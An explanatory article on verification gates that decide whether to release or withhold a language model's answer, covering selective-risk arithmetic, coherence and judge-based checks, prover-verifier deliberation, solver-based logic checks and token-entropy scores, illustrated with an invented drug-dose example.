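# Verification gates for language-model answers: semantic checks, self-consistency and evidence sufficiency

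## What a verification gate does and how it is measured

A verification gate runs one or more tests on a language model's answer before the user sees it, then either releases the answer or shows a refusal instead. Developers want gates mainly in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where a wrong answer usually does more harm than no answer. In the 1950s, decades before language models, engineers working on character-recognition machines were already asking when a machine should leave a character unidentified.

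A verification gate runs one or more tests, called *checks*, on a model's answer, called the *candidate answer*. Each check returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. It must do this without access to the true answer, because a system that had the true answer wouldn't need the model. If the gate blocks the candidate, the system returns a refusal instead, called an *abstention*.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

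A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the question and whatever text already follows it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a question q, the probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ is the product of these steps:

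P(t₁ … tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This product measures how likely the text is as a continuation of the question, not whether it is true, so a false sentence in a familiar form can score very well. Because the model samples at each step, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, describes the typical failure as a gap. The question calls for a fact that is missing from the prompt, from any documents supplied with it and from what the model absorbed in training, and the model carries on writing because its training rewarded fluent completion over caution. The usual name for the unsupported statement that results is a hallucination. Models that have no instruction about abstaining do sometimes stop at such a gap, but not reliably. Hintsanen gave three older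 OpenAI models 50 questions, only 10 of which came with adequate evidence, and without any such instruction the models declined between 30% and 50% of the 50. On another 100 questions, with the field for evidence left empty, all three answered every one. (Some of those 100 answers may well have been true. The test counted any answer as a failure because nothing in the prompt supported it.)

A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model writes its answer, a search program looks in a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input. This supplies facts that the model lacks, but Şenol points out in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) that the search can miss the right passage and the system can rely on the wrong one.

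In an invented example, a nurse asks a RAG system for the maximum daily dose of a drug for an adult with severe kidney disease. The search returns one page of the drug's leaflet, which reads, "Adults: up to 40 mg a day. For severe kidney disease see section 4.2." Section 4.2 gives a limit of 20 mg, but the search did not return it. The model's candidate answer is 40 mg a day, twice the safe limit for this patient. The wording of the answer does not reveal the mistake, and the figure comes from a genuine document and is right for most adults.

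The leaflet page and the candidate share a number, which is a much weaker relation than support, or *entailment*. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The pack holds 30 tablets of 20 mg" entails "The pack holds 600 mg of the drug", contradicts "The pack holds 50 tablets", and is neutral towards "The tablets are white". Natural language inference (NLI) models classify pairs of texts into these three classes, and several kinds of check depend on them. In the dose case, the first sentence of the page, read alone, seems to entail the candidate because the patient is an adult. The second sentence removes that inference. The whole page is neutral about this patient's limit, which could be 40 mg, 20 mg or nothing.

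### From candidate to release or abstention

With a gate in place, the system generates the candidate "40 mg a day" and stores it without displaying it while the checks run. Some checks use only the question and the candidate. Others use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, have the model answer the same question several more times, or compare the candidate with the retrieved text. A decision rule then uses the results to either release the candidate or abstain. The simplest rule releases the candidate if a single score s meets a threshold τ (s ≥ τ) and otherwise abstains. If the gate blocks the dose answer, the nurse sees something like "The documents found do not settle the dose for this patient."

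Systems without this step may never abstain. *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of agents (systems in which a model takes a series of actions towards a goal), compared runs with and without a verification layer. No unverified run ended in a refusal; the runs logged as abstentions had reached the step limit. Every verified run ended in a decision with a recorded cause, and recording the cause makes the agent easier to connect to other software.

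Some gates decide whether to answer before the model has generated a candidate answer. In Şenol's method, the model lists the information the question requires, rates its confidence in each piece, and answers only if the ratings are high enough. The same measures of success apply whether the gate runs before or after a candidate is generated.

### Neighbouring techniques

A verification gate works outside the model, on finished text, and applies its threshold whatever the model has written. A prompt can also tell the model to refuse when it is unsure, but whether the model follows that instruction depends on the same token-by-token process that produces its errors. Hintsanen tested the two approaches side by side and found that they fail on different kinds of question.

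Many systems sample several answers and choose the best by majority vote or with a second model that scores them. This can raise accuracy if at least one sample is right. But these methods always return an answer, so if all five candidates give 40 mg, the system answers 40 mg even if that dose is wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a ranking is enough to pick a winner but doesn't show how often the winner is wrong. Rewriting has a similar limit. A model that criticises and revises its own dose answer may express it better or add a caution, but section 4.2 is still missing from its input, so the revised answer needs testing as much as the original did.

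*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a method in which one model defends an answer while another challenges it and then accepts or rejects it. The paper compares this method with majority voting over eight samples and with Reflexion, in which a model critiques and refines its answer over up to five trials. These two methods return answers without a verdict on whether to report them, so the researchers had to add one. They counted the voted answer as reportable only if all eight samples agreed, and the revised answer only if it stayed the same throughout. With such a rule, voting and rewriting become gates of a sort. An ordinary gate can also send a blocked answer back for another attempt.

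### The reject option

Statisticians call the option of not answering the *reject option*. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

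The rule comes from comparing the expected losses from answering and rejecting. Let p be the probability that the most likely label is correct, e the loss from an error and r the loss from a rejection, and let a correct answer incur no loss. The expected loss is (1 − p)e from answering and r from rejecting, so the machine should answer only when p ≥ 1 − r/e. If a wrong dose does twenty times as much harm as a referral to a pharmacist, the threshold is 0.95.

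*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, as they normally do in real systems. The relative costs that the rule requires can also be hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that may disengage itself, and proposes instead choosing a tolerable error rate and answering as many cases as that rate allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls these two formulations the cost-based model and the bounded-improvement model. Work on verification gates mostly follows the bounded-improvement model.

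The vocabulary for describing verification gates comes largely from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). They described a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts a label and one that decides whether to accept the prediction, and they called the tension between answering more and making fewer errors the *risk-coverage trade-off*. At one end, the classifier answers every input with as few errors as it can, and at the other, it makes no errors, which it can always achieve by rejecting every input. They asked how much a classifier can answer while guaranteeing no errors. For some common kinds of classifier, there are input distributions on which only rejecting everything gives that guarantee.

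Geifman and El-Yaniv dropped the requirement of zero errors and applied the method to deep neural networks. One of their ten-label image classifiers was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

This framework is harder to apply to a language model than to an image classifier. An image classifier assigns a number to each label in a short, fixed list, so the largest number is an obvious candidate for p. A language model could give the dose as "40 mg", "two 20 mg tablets" or a full paragraph, and it spreads its probability over all these wordings, so no single number in its output represents the chance that the answer is true. Checks provide a substitute for p.

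### Counting what a gate releases

Suppose a model produces 100 candidate answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a gate with a single check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Released | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Blocked | 8 | 14 | 22 |

Two rates describe the check itself. *Completeness* is the share of correct candidates it accepts (90% here), and *leak* is the share of wrong candidates it accepts (30%). Two more describe what the user receives. *Coverage* is the share of questions for which the gate releases an answer (78%), and *selective risk* is the share of released answers that are wrong (6 out of 78, or 7.7%). Without the gate, 20 out of 100 answers would have been wrong.

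Lee and colleagues use the same arithmetic in general form. If π is the share of candidates that are correct, then

coverage = π × completeness + (1 − π) × leak

selective risk = (1 − π) × leak / coverage

In the second formula, selective risk can change a lot even when completeness and leak stay fixed, because π depends on the model and the questions. If the same gate receives harder questions, so that only 50 of 100 candidates are correct, it releases 45 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and selective risk rises to 25%. A developer's measurement of 7.7% on last month's questions is therefore a poor guide to next month's risk unless the mix of questions stays similar.

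Actual checks vary a good deal on these two rates. Lee and colleagues measured several on 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems, 4.26% of which were wrong. One check had a model solve the problem again from scratch and compared the results. A single fresh solution agreed with 80.2% of the correct answers and 9.0% of the wrong ones. Another check asked the model whether the proposed answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. At the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones, it accepted 72.5% of the correct answers and 54.5% of the wrong ones. By the formula, the fresh solution would reduce selective risk to about 0.5%, and the yes-or-no question would reduce it to about 3.2%.

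Published error rates use different denominators, so comparing them takes care. Selective risk divides the wrong answers by the answers released. Şenol's main measure divides them by all the questions, including those that received an abstention, which gives 6% in the example above instead of 7.7%. Across eleven models, Şenol's method cut that measure from 13.1% to 8.9%, a relative fall of 32%, and cut selective risk from 13.1% to 10.3%, a relative fall of about a fifth. The rest of the gain in the main measure came from answering only 87.6% of the questions. Both measures are legitimate, but only selective risk describes how far a user can trust an answer they are shown.

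### Ranking scores and error rates

Many checks return a graded score, and researchers commonly summarise its performance by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Computing it requires answers already marked right or wrong.

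AUROC involves no threshold, so it does not show how many answers a gate releases or how many of those are wrong. It also does not reflect the share of candidates that are correct. It averages over the whole ranking, while a gate releases only the answers above its threshold. Two invented scores for the same 80 correct and 20 wrong candidates illustrate this. Score A ranks 2 wrong answers first, then all 80 correct ones, then the other 18 wrong ones. Score B ranks 72 correct answers first, then all 20 wrong ones, then the other 8 correct ones. Both have an AUROC of exactly 0.9.

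| Answers released | Selective risk, score A | Selective risk, score B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4.0% | 0% |
| Top 72 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Top 82 | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| All 100 | 20% | 20% |

Score B is far better for a gate that must almost never make a mistake, but score A is better for one that must answer 80% of questions. No threshold on score A gets selective risk below 2.4%, because two wrong answers have the highest scores and raising the threshold only removes correct answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which studies models that judge their own answers, therefore reports ranking and abstention results separately.

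A score can also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. With perfect calibration, a threshold of 0.8 keeps selective risk at or below 20%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration is a different property from ranking, which is how well a score places correct answers above wrong ones. For example, a score that gives 0.8 to all 100 candidates above is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. If every correct answer instead scored 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the score would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would separate them perfectly.

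Lee and colleagues' results on mathematics answers show that AUROC and error can be only loosely related in practice. They used each score to select the same number of answers, 10,504 in total across fifteen test splits, and counted the wrong ones. A trained reward model with an AUROC of 0.81 kept 195 wrong answers. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.82, measured on a somewhat different portion of the data, kept 123. The answering model's average log-probability for its own solution had an AUROC of 0.71, well above chance, but kept 295 wrong answers, an error rate of 2.8% compared with 4.26% before selection. None of the thresholds tried on that score passed a statistical test for keeping selective risk under even 2% on any of the fifteen splits.

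## Checking whether an answer makes sense: relevance, contradiction and reasoning

An answer makes sense if it addresses the question, does not contradict itself and reaches a conclusion that follows from the reasons it gives. People often call all of this semantic or logical coherence, but an answer can have any one of these properties without the others, and each needs its own check. Suppose the model writes out its candidate for the nurse in full:

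"The leaflet sets a limit of 40 mg a day for adults. The patient is an adult with severe kidney disease. The maximum dose for this patient is therefore 40 mg a day."

Checks for coherence use only the question and this text, not the leaflet.

### Relevance

A *cycle-consistency* check tests relevance by working back from the answer to the question. A model receives the answer alone and writes the question that most likely prompted it. A second call compares this inferred question with the original. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) prompts the model to check whether the two questions share a core topic and the same key requirements, and whether an answer to one would also answer the other.

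From the full candidate, a model would probably infer "What is the maximum daily dose for an adult with severe kidney disease?", which matches the nurse's question, so the wrong answer passes. If the candidate had been only "Adults can take up to 40 mg a day", the inferred question would leave out the kidney disease and the comparison should fail. The check can therefore catch an answer to an easier question than the one the nurse asked. But it depends on whether the answer repeats the patient's condition, and the model can repeat the condition without taking it into account. The check can also reject a correct short answer such as "20 mg", because nobody could infer the question from it, so a system that uses this check needs answers in complete sentences.

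### Contradiction

The usual test for contradiction splits the answer into statements and gives them in pairs to an NLI model, which estimates the probability that one contradicts the other. The answer fails if any pair scores above a set threshold. An answer with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten statements make 45, or 90 if the model reads each pair in both orders. The nurse's answer passes because no two of its three statements conflict.

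Testing statements in pairs misses contradictions that need three or more statements. "Each tablet contains 20 mg", "The patient takes two tablets a day" and "The patient takes 30 mg a day" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. The test can also flag statements that are consistent. A careful answer to the nurse might read, "Adults can take up to 40 mg a day. Adults with severe kidney disease can take up to 20 mg." The second sentence is an exception to the first, but an NLI model could well mark the pair as a contradiction. In that case the check would block the correct answer and release the wrong one, which gives only one figure.

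### Reasoning

A step check goes through an argument in order, using a model to check whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. *Backward verification* hides one of the facts given in the question, supplies the proposed answer instead, and has a model work out the hidden fact. Suppose a patient needs 120 mg a day in three equal doses and the model answers 30 mg per dose. With the daily total hidden, three doses of 30 mg give 90 mg, which differs from the 120 mg in the question and shows that the answer is wrong.

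The nurse's answer passes both tests. If the limit for adults is 40 mg and the patient is an adult, then 40 mg follows. A strict checker might object that general limits often have exceptions, but that objection relies on knowledge of medicines that isn't in the answer. Working backward from a patient limit of 40 mg gives an adult limit of 40 mg, which repeats the same false assumption. Hiding the kidney disease instead would not help, because neither 40 mg nor 20 mg is enough to identify the patient's illness. Backward verification is most useful in calculations, where the answer and the remaining facts determine the hidden fact.

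### Why coherence is not enough

The case for blocking incoherent answers is strongest for contradictions, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true and the answer must therefore contain an error. The case is weaker for irrelevance and bad reasoning. An irrelevant answer can be true, though useless to the person who asked, and bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion. If the model had reached 20 mg through a muddled calculation, a step check would block the right dose. An answer can thus give the correct figure without being coherent, although it must be coherent to be both relevant and properly justified.

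A coherent answer can still be false. Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, and *sound* if its premises are also true. Only a sound argument guarantees a true conclusion. The argument for 40 mg is valid but unsound, because the leaflet's limit does not apply to all adults.

If the dose in the candidate were changed from 40 mg to 20 mg or 400 mg throughout, the text would still address the same question, contain no contradiction and reach a conclusion that follows. A check that looked only at these properties would have to give all three versions the same verdict. Real checks can do somewhat better because the language models that run them learned many facts in training. A model might reject 400 mg of a familiar drug, but how well this works depends on what it knows about that drug.

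### Asking a model to judge the answer

Many systems rely on that knowledge openly and have a language model judge whether the answer is correct. Lee and Liang combine such judgements with cycle consistency in a three-stage verifier. The first stage checks cycle consistency. In the second, the model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors. In the third, it works out its own solution, compares it with the answer, and accepts the answer only if it is complete and at least 95% correct. The system repeats each stage up to five times, and a single rejection eliminates the answer.

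This verifier filters training data rather than answers for users. A model generates up to eight solutions to each practice question, judges them itself, and then trains on those that pass. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the full filter raised scores on two mathematics competitions by an average of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 points for a filter that checked only whether the solution was correct. The extra stages therefore helped, but these scores measure the trained model's performance, not how many wrong solutions the filter let through. A few wrong solutions among thousands may do little harm in training, but a user would see every wrong answer that a gate let through. The prompt for factual errors also includes an instruction to lean towards accepting when unsure, which would be unsuitable for a gate that checks drug doses.

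Lee and Liang also used the verifier on live test questions to look for an acceptable answer among eight. That took up to 168 model calls per question and gave similar gains, 8.7 and 6.0 points on the two competitions.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the three stages in *UQ* to screen answers to unsolved questions. They first tested the screening on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions with known answers. Five models of the time supplied 500 candidate answers, of which only about 13% were correct. In the table, completeness and selective risk come from the published figures, and leak is calculated from them.

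| Judge | Completeness | Leak | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one plain question | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| o3, one plain question | 78% | 45% | 79% |
| o3, three stages, each run three times | 34% | 11% | 69% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 60% |

When simply asked whether an answer was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted almost everything. The strictest arrangement cut leak to about 6%, but so few candidates were correct that most of the released answers were still wrong. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% that rejecting every answer would have scored. More repetition did not reliably help either. With o3, running each stage five times instead of three lowered completeness and raised selective risk.

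Nie and colleagues then applied the three stages to 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Human reviewers could check 91 of the 144 questions with answers that passed, and they accepted answers to only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that did not exist. An invented reference can fit the argument it supports, so checking the argument alone may not reveal it.

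They also found that models overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. The three-stage version with o3 removed most of this bias. o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was better at judging answers.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a model judged whether programs met their specifications. It accepted only 2 of 103 incorrect programs but rejected 56 of 103 correct ones. As a gate, it would have had a leak of 2% and a completeness of 46%, almost the opposite of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fault on the exam questions. A developer cannot assume that a judge will behave the same way on different tasks.

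### When a model judges itself

Having a model judge its own answer takes the fewest resources. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested this on multiple-choice questions with five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, all much smaller than today's leading systems. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token. It was then asked whether its choice was correct, and the probability it gave to "True" became the confidence score. The paper compared this score with one based only on the options' average log-probabilities from the first step.

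Self-judgement worked most clearly for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. With coverage fixed at 80%, it cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. With the error rate capped at 10%, it let the model answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 0.9%.

Part of this gain reflects a weak baseline, since the average log-probability ranked Qwen-7B's answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.555). Using each option's total log-probability instead gave an error rate of 23.5% at the same coverage, without a second call. That method also chose some different answers, so better choices may account for some of its advantage. Self-judgement still did better under a strict gate, with an error rate of 12.1% at 50% coverage, compared with 14.8% for the total log-probability.

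Results were weaker on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and the total log-probability again did better, at 37.5%. Two of the other models ranked their answers worse with the extra question than without it. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Rewording the prompt moved another model from slightly better than the average-probability score to clearly worse.

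One plausible explanation is that a model can detect weak reasoning when it rechecks an answer, but is as likely to accept a misconception the second time as the first. The paper offers this only as an interpretation, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. If this is right, self-judgement is least useful when the model has learned something false.

### Having one model challenge another

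Sedoc and colleagues tested prover-verifier deliberation, in which one model, the prover, gives an answer with a short argument and three to five separate supporting claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover must defend the claim and may change its answer. If the verifier has not accepted or rejected the argument after a fixed number of turns, the exchange ends in rejection. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed its answer.

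Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The system reported 77% of the answers. Of these, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of the answers it withheld. If it had reported every answer, 76.8% would have been correct, so the method reduced selective risk (the error rate among reported answers) from 23.2% to 15.8%, using about three model calls per question. A version that required at least one challenge reported 65% of the answers, of which 89.9% were correct, and used about six calls per question.

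Sampling the prover eight times and reporting only unanimous answers did better still, with 91.5% correct at 72% coverage, but took eight calls. The two methods make different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on 12 wrong answers. Deliberation withheld 8 of these, but also withheld 27 right answers on which the samples agreed.

A verifier can check how one step follows from another without knowing the answer. But it needs some relevant knowledge to question a false fact that the prover states confidently. Sedoc and colleagues use this difference to explain the same pair of models' results on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 15.2% of the reported answers were correct, about 7 percentage points lower than for the withheld ones. They suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not assess. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as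 verifier, reported answers were correct more often than withheld ones, as expected (59.0% versus 31.0%).

In the dose example, a verifier's question about whether the adult limit still applies in severe kidney disease could well lead the prover to withdraw its answer. But generating that question requires the information that kidney disease often calls for lower doses. A verifier without that information would accept the three claims because they are consistent with one another.

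### Translating answers into logic

Formal logic offers a stricter test of reasoning. A *solver* is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It can detect contradictions even when they involve three or more statements. But a person or a model first has to translate the answer into logic.

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document of rules and the service turns it into a *policy*, a set of variables and logical rules, which the customer reviews and tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time staff are eligible for benefits. Language models translate a user's question and the answer into values for the variables, and the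 service tests these values against the rules. It returns its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to let the answer through.

For the drug leaflet, a correct policy would contain two rules:

- If the patient is an adult and does not have severe kidney disease, the maximum daily dose is 40 mg.
- If the patient is an adult and has severe kidney disease, the maximum daily dose is 20 mg.

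From these rules and the facts about the patient, a solver can prove that the candidate is wrong, because the policy includes the missing fact from section 4.2. If the policy came only from the page the search returned, its single rule might be that the adult maximum is 40 mg. The solver would then use valid logic to prove that the wrong dose is correct.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, which is the seller's own best-case figure. According to the documentation, a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture, so a student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows late homework could pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The documentation also warns that accuracy depends on how well the models translate ordinary language into those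 variables.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied errors in this kind of translation. Suppose a model reverses an inequality, writing "the dose is at least 20 mg" instead of "the dose is at most 20 mg". Each version allows some doses, so a solver that tests whether the rule can be satisfied returns "yes" for both. The solver could expose the mistake by looking for a dose that satisfies one version and not the other, but this requires a correct translation, which a system in use does not have.

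To fix this, they trained a language model on examples that a solver had labelled in this way, so that it could judge a translation from the original text alone. Its AUROC on 488 translations was 0.950, compared with 0.578 for cycle consistency, which translates the logic back into English and compares it with the original. The solver's verdict alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when right and wrong translations produce the same verdict. The trained model still makes errors, so the complete system no longer proves that the answer is right.

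Sometimes the original sentence has more than one reading. "Halve the dose in kidney disease or liver disease with jaundice" leaves open whether a kidney patient without jaundice needs the lower dose. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) notes that if the translator silently picks one reading, the later checks can pass even though the rule is wrong. It uses a solver to test whether different translations of the same sentence are equivalent, and treats persistent disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. This method cannot detect a misreading that all the translations share.

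## Token entropy: uncertainty within a single answer

*Token entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens at each point in an answer. It is close to zero when nearly all the probability falls on one token, and high when many tokens are about equally likely. A gate can compute it from the answer the model has already produced, without a second model call or any documents, so it adds almost no computation.

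### Entropy and the probability of the chosen token

If p(v) is the probability of token v at one position, given the question and the answer so far, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the model's training text occasionally mentioned the drug's limit for kidney patients. When the model reaches the dose, it gives "40" a probability of 0.8 and "20" 0.2. The entropy at that position is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50 nats.

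A related score uses only the token the software drew. The score is that token's negative log-probability, which is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for "40" and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for "20". Entropy is the average of these two values weighted by their probabilities, so it is 0.50 whichever token the software drew, as Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*.

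Unlike negative log-probability, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens. If "40" still has a probability of 0.8 but the other 0.2 is spread evenly over twenty tokens, the entropy rises to 1.10 nats while the negative log-probability of "40" stays at 0.22. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) gives this sensitivity as a reason to use entropy. But it isn't clear that the extra information helps, since "40" has a probability of 0.8 in both cases.

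Papers name these scores inconsistently. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token and the "sequence NLL" as separate scores. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses "sequence NLL" for the mean and counts it among its entropy-based methods, although the score uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. *Think Short* calls the same mean "perplexity", but notes that it is the logarithm of perplexity.

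### Reducing an answer to one score

Each token in an answer has its own entropy, but a gate needs one number. The usual choices are the entropy of the first token, the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or the entropy of only the tokens that state the answer. Two invented ten-token answers show how much the choice matters.

The first answer is the wrong one, "40 mg", written out as a sentence. The dose token has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the other nine have 0.02 each. The second answer is correct. This time the search returned section 4.2, and the model is almost certain to write "20", but its sentence is equally likely to open with "The", "For", "Adults" or "Patients", so the first token has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The other nine tokens again have 0.02 each.

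| Score (nats) | Wrong answer, dose in doubt | Correct answer, only wording in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Dose token only | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Only the last of the four scores is higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one, as a useful score should be. With the other three, any threshold that blocks the wrong answer also blocks the correct one.

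The mean fails on the wrong answer because nine low-entropy tokens dilute the one that matters. A gate that blocks answers with a mean above 0.1 would release "40 mg". Padding the same answer to fifty tokens would have lowered the mean to 0.03. Summing the entropies avoids the dilution but penalises length. Fifty tokens at 0.02 each add up to 1.0, more than the 0.68 for the doubtful ten-token answer.

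Dilution can happen inside a single name. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to explain who Obama is and answers "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The model's confidence is near zero up to "Harry Potter", which makes no sense as a reply. It is close to the maximum from "Philosopher's" onwards, because those words nearly always follow, so a longer wrong title gets a higher average confidence.

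The maximum token entropy captures a single uncertain word, but it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about phrasing. Moslonka and colleagues report false alarms of this kind for their own entropy-based scores, especially at the start of answers, where many continuations are possible. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a high value by chance.

The first token's entropy works well if the answer starts with the fact, as in "40 mg". Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. That would not help with a full sentence, where the first such token might be "The". This method therefore conflicts with the relevance check described earlier, which needs complete sentences.

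Scoring only the answer tokens does best in the table, but the gate has to find them, which is easy for a dose and hard for a paragraph of advice. The model may also be uncertain about a neighbouring word, such as whether the patient takes 40 mg once or twice a day. Each token's probability also depends on the text before it. In the nurse's three-sentence answer, the first sentence already gives the adult limit as 40 mg, so by the final dose the model might give "40" a probability of 0.99, for an entropy of 0.06. The more important question is whether the adult limit applies to this patient, and that may never have appeared as a choice between two tokens.

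### How well the scores separate right from wrong

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets. One, which they call perplexity, scores a single answer by the probabilities of its chosen tokens. These are the AUROC values for perplexity on selected tasks, averaged where a task has several datasets.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
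|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Summarising | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Calling software tools | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Three of these figures (Qwen3 8B on summaries and tools, Qwen3 14B on retrieved documents) are identical to those published for a different, sampling-based method, which may be a copying error. The general pattern holds without them. The score does best where the output is short or has a fixed form, and is little better than chance on summaries, where many different texts could be faithful. Asking the model whether its own answer was true did better than perplexity on question answering for both Qwen models and worse for both Llama models.

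Moslonka and colleagues tested mean entropy using the 15 likeliest tokens at each position and four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.81. They also trained a score that weights the mean and the maximum by the rank of each candidate token, and its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86. On WebQuestions, which they did not use for training, the mean had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68 and the trained score 0.65 to 0.73. Training changed the weights and added the maximum at the same time, so the maximum alone may not explain the gain.

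The paper also reports a test closer to the nurse's case. Models answered 50 questions written for the test about an 81-page financial report, with and without the relevant pages. Mean entropy separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91, so a missing page often does have a detectable effect on the token probabilities. The nurse's case is harder because the system did retrieve a page, and that page contains a plausible wrong number.

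Gabriel and Wang turned the first token's entropy, H, into a confidence score, 1 − H/ln K, using the K = 100 most likely tokens. The dose token above would score 0.89. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions cover people, places and works, many of them obscure. The score's average AUROC was 0.82, slightly above the 0.79 for a method that samples ten further answers and compares their meanings. The models had to answer briefly and without documents, which suits a first-token score. The experiment did not include the mean or the sequence log-probability, so it doesn't show whether the first-token score is better than either.

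An older experiment suggests that the best choice of score depends on the questions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, scored answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, by the lowest token probability and by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The lowest probability was among the best scores on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and among the worst on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its F1, which combines precision and recall at a chosen threshold, was higher than the mean's on four of six datasets and lower on the two that required arithmetic.

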